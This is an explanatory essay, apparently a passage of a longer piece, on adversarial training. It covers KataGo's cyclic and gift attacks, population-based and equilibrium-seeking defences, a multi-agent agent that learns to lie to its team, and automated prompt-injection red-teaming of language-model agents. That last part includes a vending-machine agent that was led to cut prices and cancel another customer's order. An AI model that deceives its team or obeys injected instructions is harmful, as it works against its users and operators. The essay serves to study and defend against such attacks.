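Tseng and colleagues also found the gift attack, which doesn't use rings. It exploits a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has a single stone in a cramped spot and places a second one next to it. The attacker captures both by placing one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would put the board back as it was before KataGo placed its second stone, so the rule forbids it and KataGo has given away two stones for nothing. The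 attacker sets up the position so that the exchange also brings one of its dead groups back to life, which can decide the game.

The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving away the stones would not have helped. The attacker trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it did worse when KataGo searched more.

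In February 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. The researchers retrained a cyclic attacker again, and it learned to build a longer, larger ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions can only prepare KataGo for attacks people have already seen, so Tseng and colleagues tried to find attacks automatically. They started with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and trained each in turn. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once KataGo stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker until it won most games or used up its computing budget. They did this for nine rounds.

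In each round, KataGo soon learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time with a moderate amount of search. It seldom reached 100%, even though the attacker still played badly by ordinary standards. The last attacker won 42% of games against the last version of KataGo when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Training that attacker took 26% as much computation as training KataGo.

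The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo. It used less than 5% of KataGo's training computation. These are the main results against the defended networks:

| KataGo's training | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
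| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |

The undefended KataGo lost 97% of games when it examined 4,096 positions per move. Nine rounds of training made an attack that used little compute almost useless against KataGo at that level of search, but did not stop one that used more.

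All the attackers in the nine rounds captured rings, which differed in location, size and the stones inside them. A person would defend against all of them in almost the same way. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common. If David Wu is right that the network miscounts the liberties of any ring, training may have taught it exceptions without correcting how it counts.

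Tseng and colleagues give two reasons for hope. Blocking any fixed attack is cheap, so a Go program that trained on enough different attacks might eventually resist all of them. And during the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. (The last attacker's 26% is consistent with this, because KataGo's total includes its original training.)

The second figure is less reassuring than it may sound, because a defender who wants to block attacks in advance has to find them first, and so has to do both parts of the work. A faster way of finding attacks would help the defender, but outsiders could use it too. Tseng and colleagues suggest training the network to withstand harmful changes to its own internal activity, which could avoid the need to find a real sequence of moves that causes those changes.

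### Practising against a population

Another approach is to train an agent against many opponents from the start. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained one agent against *n* opponents that differed only in their random initial networks. The agent and its opponents took turns learning. Each opponent trained for as long as the agent, so training took *n* + 1 times as much computation as training the agent alone.

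They tested this in two small games. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. In Simple Push, each agent tries to be close to a target and keep the other away, but only one knows which of two landmarks is the target.

The researchers couldn't find a successful attack in Simple Push. They then let each agent send one of 50 meaningless symbols to the other at every step. The symbols had no other effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them, but attacks on agents trained by self-play now worked. The attacks failed when there were only ten symbols. The victims may have come to rely on the symbols, but adding symbols also made training less stable and may have produced weaker victims.

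Population training worked well in Simple Push. An attacker that knew the target and trained for as long as its victim scored almost twice the normal amount against a victim trained by self-play, but only about the normal amount against one trained with a population. Training with 16 opponents worked no better than training with two.

The results in Laser Tag were weaker. An attacker needed nearly twice as long to start beating a victim trained against 80 opponents as to start beating one trained through self-play. The defender used 81 times as much computation to roughly double the attacker's training time. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, whereas their average results against self-play victims got worse after a while. Some of the self-play victims were already hard to exploit.

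Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation can still be worthwhile because many attackers have little computing power, and a company can limit how much they practise by restricting how often outsiders use its system. They also suspect that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many positions it has. That would explain why two opponents were enough in Simple Push, but results from two small games aren't enough to confirm it.

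### Looking for an equilibrium directly

Opponents that differ only in their random starting points may all learn much the same strategy. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles, a method that instead trains each new opponent to exploit weaknesses in the existing policies. The method keeps a list of policies and finds the equilibrium of a smaller game in which players can only choose from that list. It then trains a best response to that equilibrium, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

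In rock-paper-scissors, if the list contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium of the game restricted to those two moves is to play paper every time, so the best response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No response beats this, so the procedure stops at an unexploitable policy.

In a large game, the researchers have to train a neural network to approximate each best response. If the training misses a strategy such as the cyclic attack, the procedure can stop too early, for much the same reason that practical self-play falls short of fictitious play. AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, used a related method with a large league of agents, some of which were trained to exploit others.

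Counterfactual regret minimisation needs no separate opponents. After each practice game, a player calculates its regret for each alternative, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that alternative. It then plays each alternative in proportion to the total regret for it so far. For example, a player who loses with rock against paper would have gained 1 point by playing paper and 2 by playing scissors, so it next plays paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the player's average policy approaches an equilibrium as it keeps practising.

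Programs based on this method have beaten professional poker players, but Czempin and Gleave note that it is hard to apply to games with very many states. The 2022 program DeepNash approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go. These successes show that the methods can produce strong players, but they are weaker evidence that those players are hard to exploit, since KataGo also beats professionals and can still be exploited. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying response oracles or DeepNash's method in Go, but they did not test either against the cyclic attack.

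The theory is also less helpful with more than two players. Ma and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium among many competing agents is computationally hard, and that no known method is fast in every case.

### Learning to ignore a liar

All the victims so far stopped learning when the attack began. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) compared frozen victims with victims that could learn again. They trained a team of agents to share information, such as which parts of a map they had already covered. They then replaced one member with an agent rewarded only for its own performance, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed frozen.

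The newcomer learned to lie. The researchers trained a second network to translate the agents' messages back into maps, and found that the team's messages were accurate while the newcomer's were false. These lies more than doubled its reward compared with a newcomer that could not send messages. The researchers then let the team resume training. The table gives the average reward per agent:

| Task | Team before | Team, frozen | Team, after relearning | Liar, team frozen | Liar, team relearned |
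|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a map | 67 | 46 | 61 | 104 | 33 |
| Covering half a map | 53 | 35 | 51 | 91 | 10 |
| Finding a path | 29 | 9 | 27 | 38 | 6 |

The team recovered most of its loss, and the liar earned less than a newcomer that sent no messages had. However, the liar had no chance to respond. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together for later work, so this result is closer to a single round of retraining KataGo than to a continuing contest. The liar's advantage also depended on competition. When it and the team worked in separate areas, its false messages made no difference to their results.

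### Signals that a mimic can't copy

In *Seq2Seq Mimic Games* (Leni, Levine and Quigley, 2018), three agents keep learning as they play a game. Two of them, blue and red, each send a short message to the third, the interrogator, which has to work out which agent sent each message. Blue earns a reward when the interrogator recognises it, and red earns one when the interrogator mistakes it for blue. The symbols in the messages have no meaning at the start. After each round, all three agents learn who sent each message and adjust their policies.

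When blue and red had the same abilities, red copied blue's messages and the interrogator could not tell the two agents apart. The interrogator succeeded in only two of the seven versions of the game. In one, blue could send up to six symbols and red only five, and blue used the extra length to identify itself. When the researchers gave red the longer limit instead, red did not use it, because a six-symbol message would have identified it as red.

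In the other successful version, red's network had four units per layer and blue's had eight. Blue settled on a constant message, but red's small network could not copy it reliably because new learning disrupted what it had already learned. When red had eight units per layer and blue had 16, red copied blue successfully. Blue therefore needed a message that red could not produce, and having a larger network than red did not guarantee one.

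The networks were tiny and sent at most eight symbols, and Leni and colleagues report only whether the interrogator could tell the senders apart at the end, not how often it was right. Still, learning alone did not protect the honest signal, because the mimic learned too. This fits what biologists found about egg patterns, which protect a host only while they are hard to copy.

Mimicry can also be harmless or even useful. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, simulated pairs of agents that had to meet at a resource to collect it. The resources sometimes gave off signals, and in some versions the agents could copy these signals. Copying helped the agents start communicating, because their partners had already learned to go towards the resources' signals. When agents could copy only one of the five resource signals, they copied it much more around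 the time their results started to improve, and less after their results began to level off. Agents that could copy all the signals, and had no others, did somewhat worse in the end than agents that could copy none, so even partners with the same goal benefit from knowing who sent a message.

### Hardening language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents now routinely use adversarial training, mainly against prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an automated attacker, itself a language model, searches for hidden instructions that the agent will obey. The developers then train the agent on these examples to ignore the instructions and finish the user's task.

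An attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever has worked, so recent methods also encourage it to vary its wording. Results with KataGo suggest that this could leave gaps in the defense, because attacks that look different can exploit the same weakness, and a victim can learn to resist some of them without losing that weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned reward for making the defenders fail, and they earned reward for resisting its attacks and completing their tasks. In scenarios it had not trained on, the attacker found successful attacks on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also practised on a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Its attacks then worked on the real agent, which cut prices and cancelled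 another customer's order.

OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version of that model, Sol, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in material an agent was processing did better, succeeding about 3% to 4% of the time across three versions of the model. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, as the average for Sol was, an attacker would need only 18 attempts to have an even chance of success:

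1 − 0.9623¹⁸ ≈ 50%.

The 0.05% figure resembles KataGo's perfect record against the original cyclic attacker, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. OpenAI tested the model in new environments, so it had not just memorised particular examples, but a stricter test would train a new attacker against the finished model. OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things it should refuse. It reused attacks from earlier tests and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The new rounds better indicate how the model would do against an attacker that adapts.

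Success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports that, according to the February 2026 system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards around the model.

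If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist nearly every attempt. An average rate can therefore make an agent seem safer than it is on its weakest task.

Later models did better in some tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing another Anthropic system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time with Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% with the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the new models' overall resistance to attack as broadly comparable to their predecessors', though one new model had the best result so far on an outside company's injection test.

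A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests, which is like a host throwing out more of its own eggs. OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for this and found that it had not lost normal abilities or become too ready to refuse. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) reports that training an attacker and defender together reduced harmful outputs by 95% and increased refusals by only 5%.

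Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that when attack and repair alternate, attackers practise on outdated models and defenders are always behind. They instead train one model continuously in both roles. If training reached an equilibrium of this game, the defender would respond safely to any prompt. However, KataGo's self-play should also have reached an equilibrium in theory, and it did not. The attacker and defender might also have the same blind spots, since they are the same model.

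Two newer projects guard against some of these problems. *CoER* (2026) trains a separate attacker and defender, each against current and past versions of the other, and also trains the defender on ordinary tasks without attacks. This mix resembles the training that kept the simulated runner from forgetting how to play against ordinary blockers. *CoDeL* (2026) keeps a population of attacks for each task and combines or alters them to produce new ones.

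Developers don't expect to finish this work soon. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it a long-term challenge. The company released a retrained model with stronger safeguards after its automated attacker found a new type of attack on its browser agent. Anthropic runs a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find attacks that its own tests have missed.

### Host defences in machines

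A contest between attacker and victim can escalate, with each side keeping its old abilities and adding new ones, or it can cycle. KataGo's nine rounds mostly escalated. Its training data still included games from every earlier round, so it kept practising against old attacks. Cuckoo hosts have no such record, and the reed warblers at Wicken Fen relaxed their defences as cuckoos became rarer. Similarly, the runner that trained only against its attacker lost its ordinary skills. A developer who dropped old attacks from the training data to save computation might produce cycles in machines too.

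Differences between females' eggs protect some host species, and Ma and colleagues tried a similar defense by switching their simulated predators between different policies. When the attackers could train against every policy in the set, switching changed the attack's effect by less than 0.3%. When they could train against only a third of the policies, switching reduced the effect by about 13% on average and 43% at best, but in four of 30 settings the attack became slightly stronger. The policies may have been too similar, since Ma and colleagues recommend making them more varied. They also recommend replacing the policies regularly.

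A company can limit an attacker's attempts by blocking an account after a few suspicious requests. A cuckoo finch faces a similar limit, since it gets only one try with each egg. Blocking accounts helps less if the attacker can practise elsewhere, as GPT-Red did on the simulated vending machine.

Hosts also defend at several stages, and the safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6 similarly add a stage of defense to the model's own. The safeguards stopped roughly a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 200 attempts. But an attacker with many attempts can search for one that gets past both the model and the safeguards.

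Learning during use is the animal defence that developers have copied least in machines. Reed warblers can respond to a cuckoo they have just seen, while a frozen policy stays the same until its developers update it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program could update itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Ma and colleagues continually retrained their predators, but this gave only limited protection, probably because each update changed the policy too little. Larger or faster updates might work better, but they would be harder to check for new faults, and an attacker could try to influence what the policy learns.
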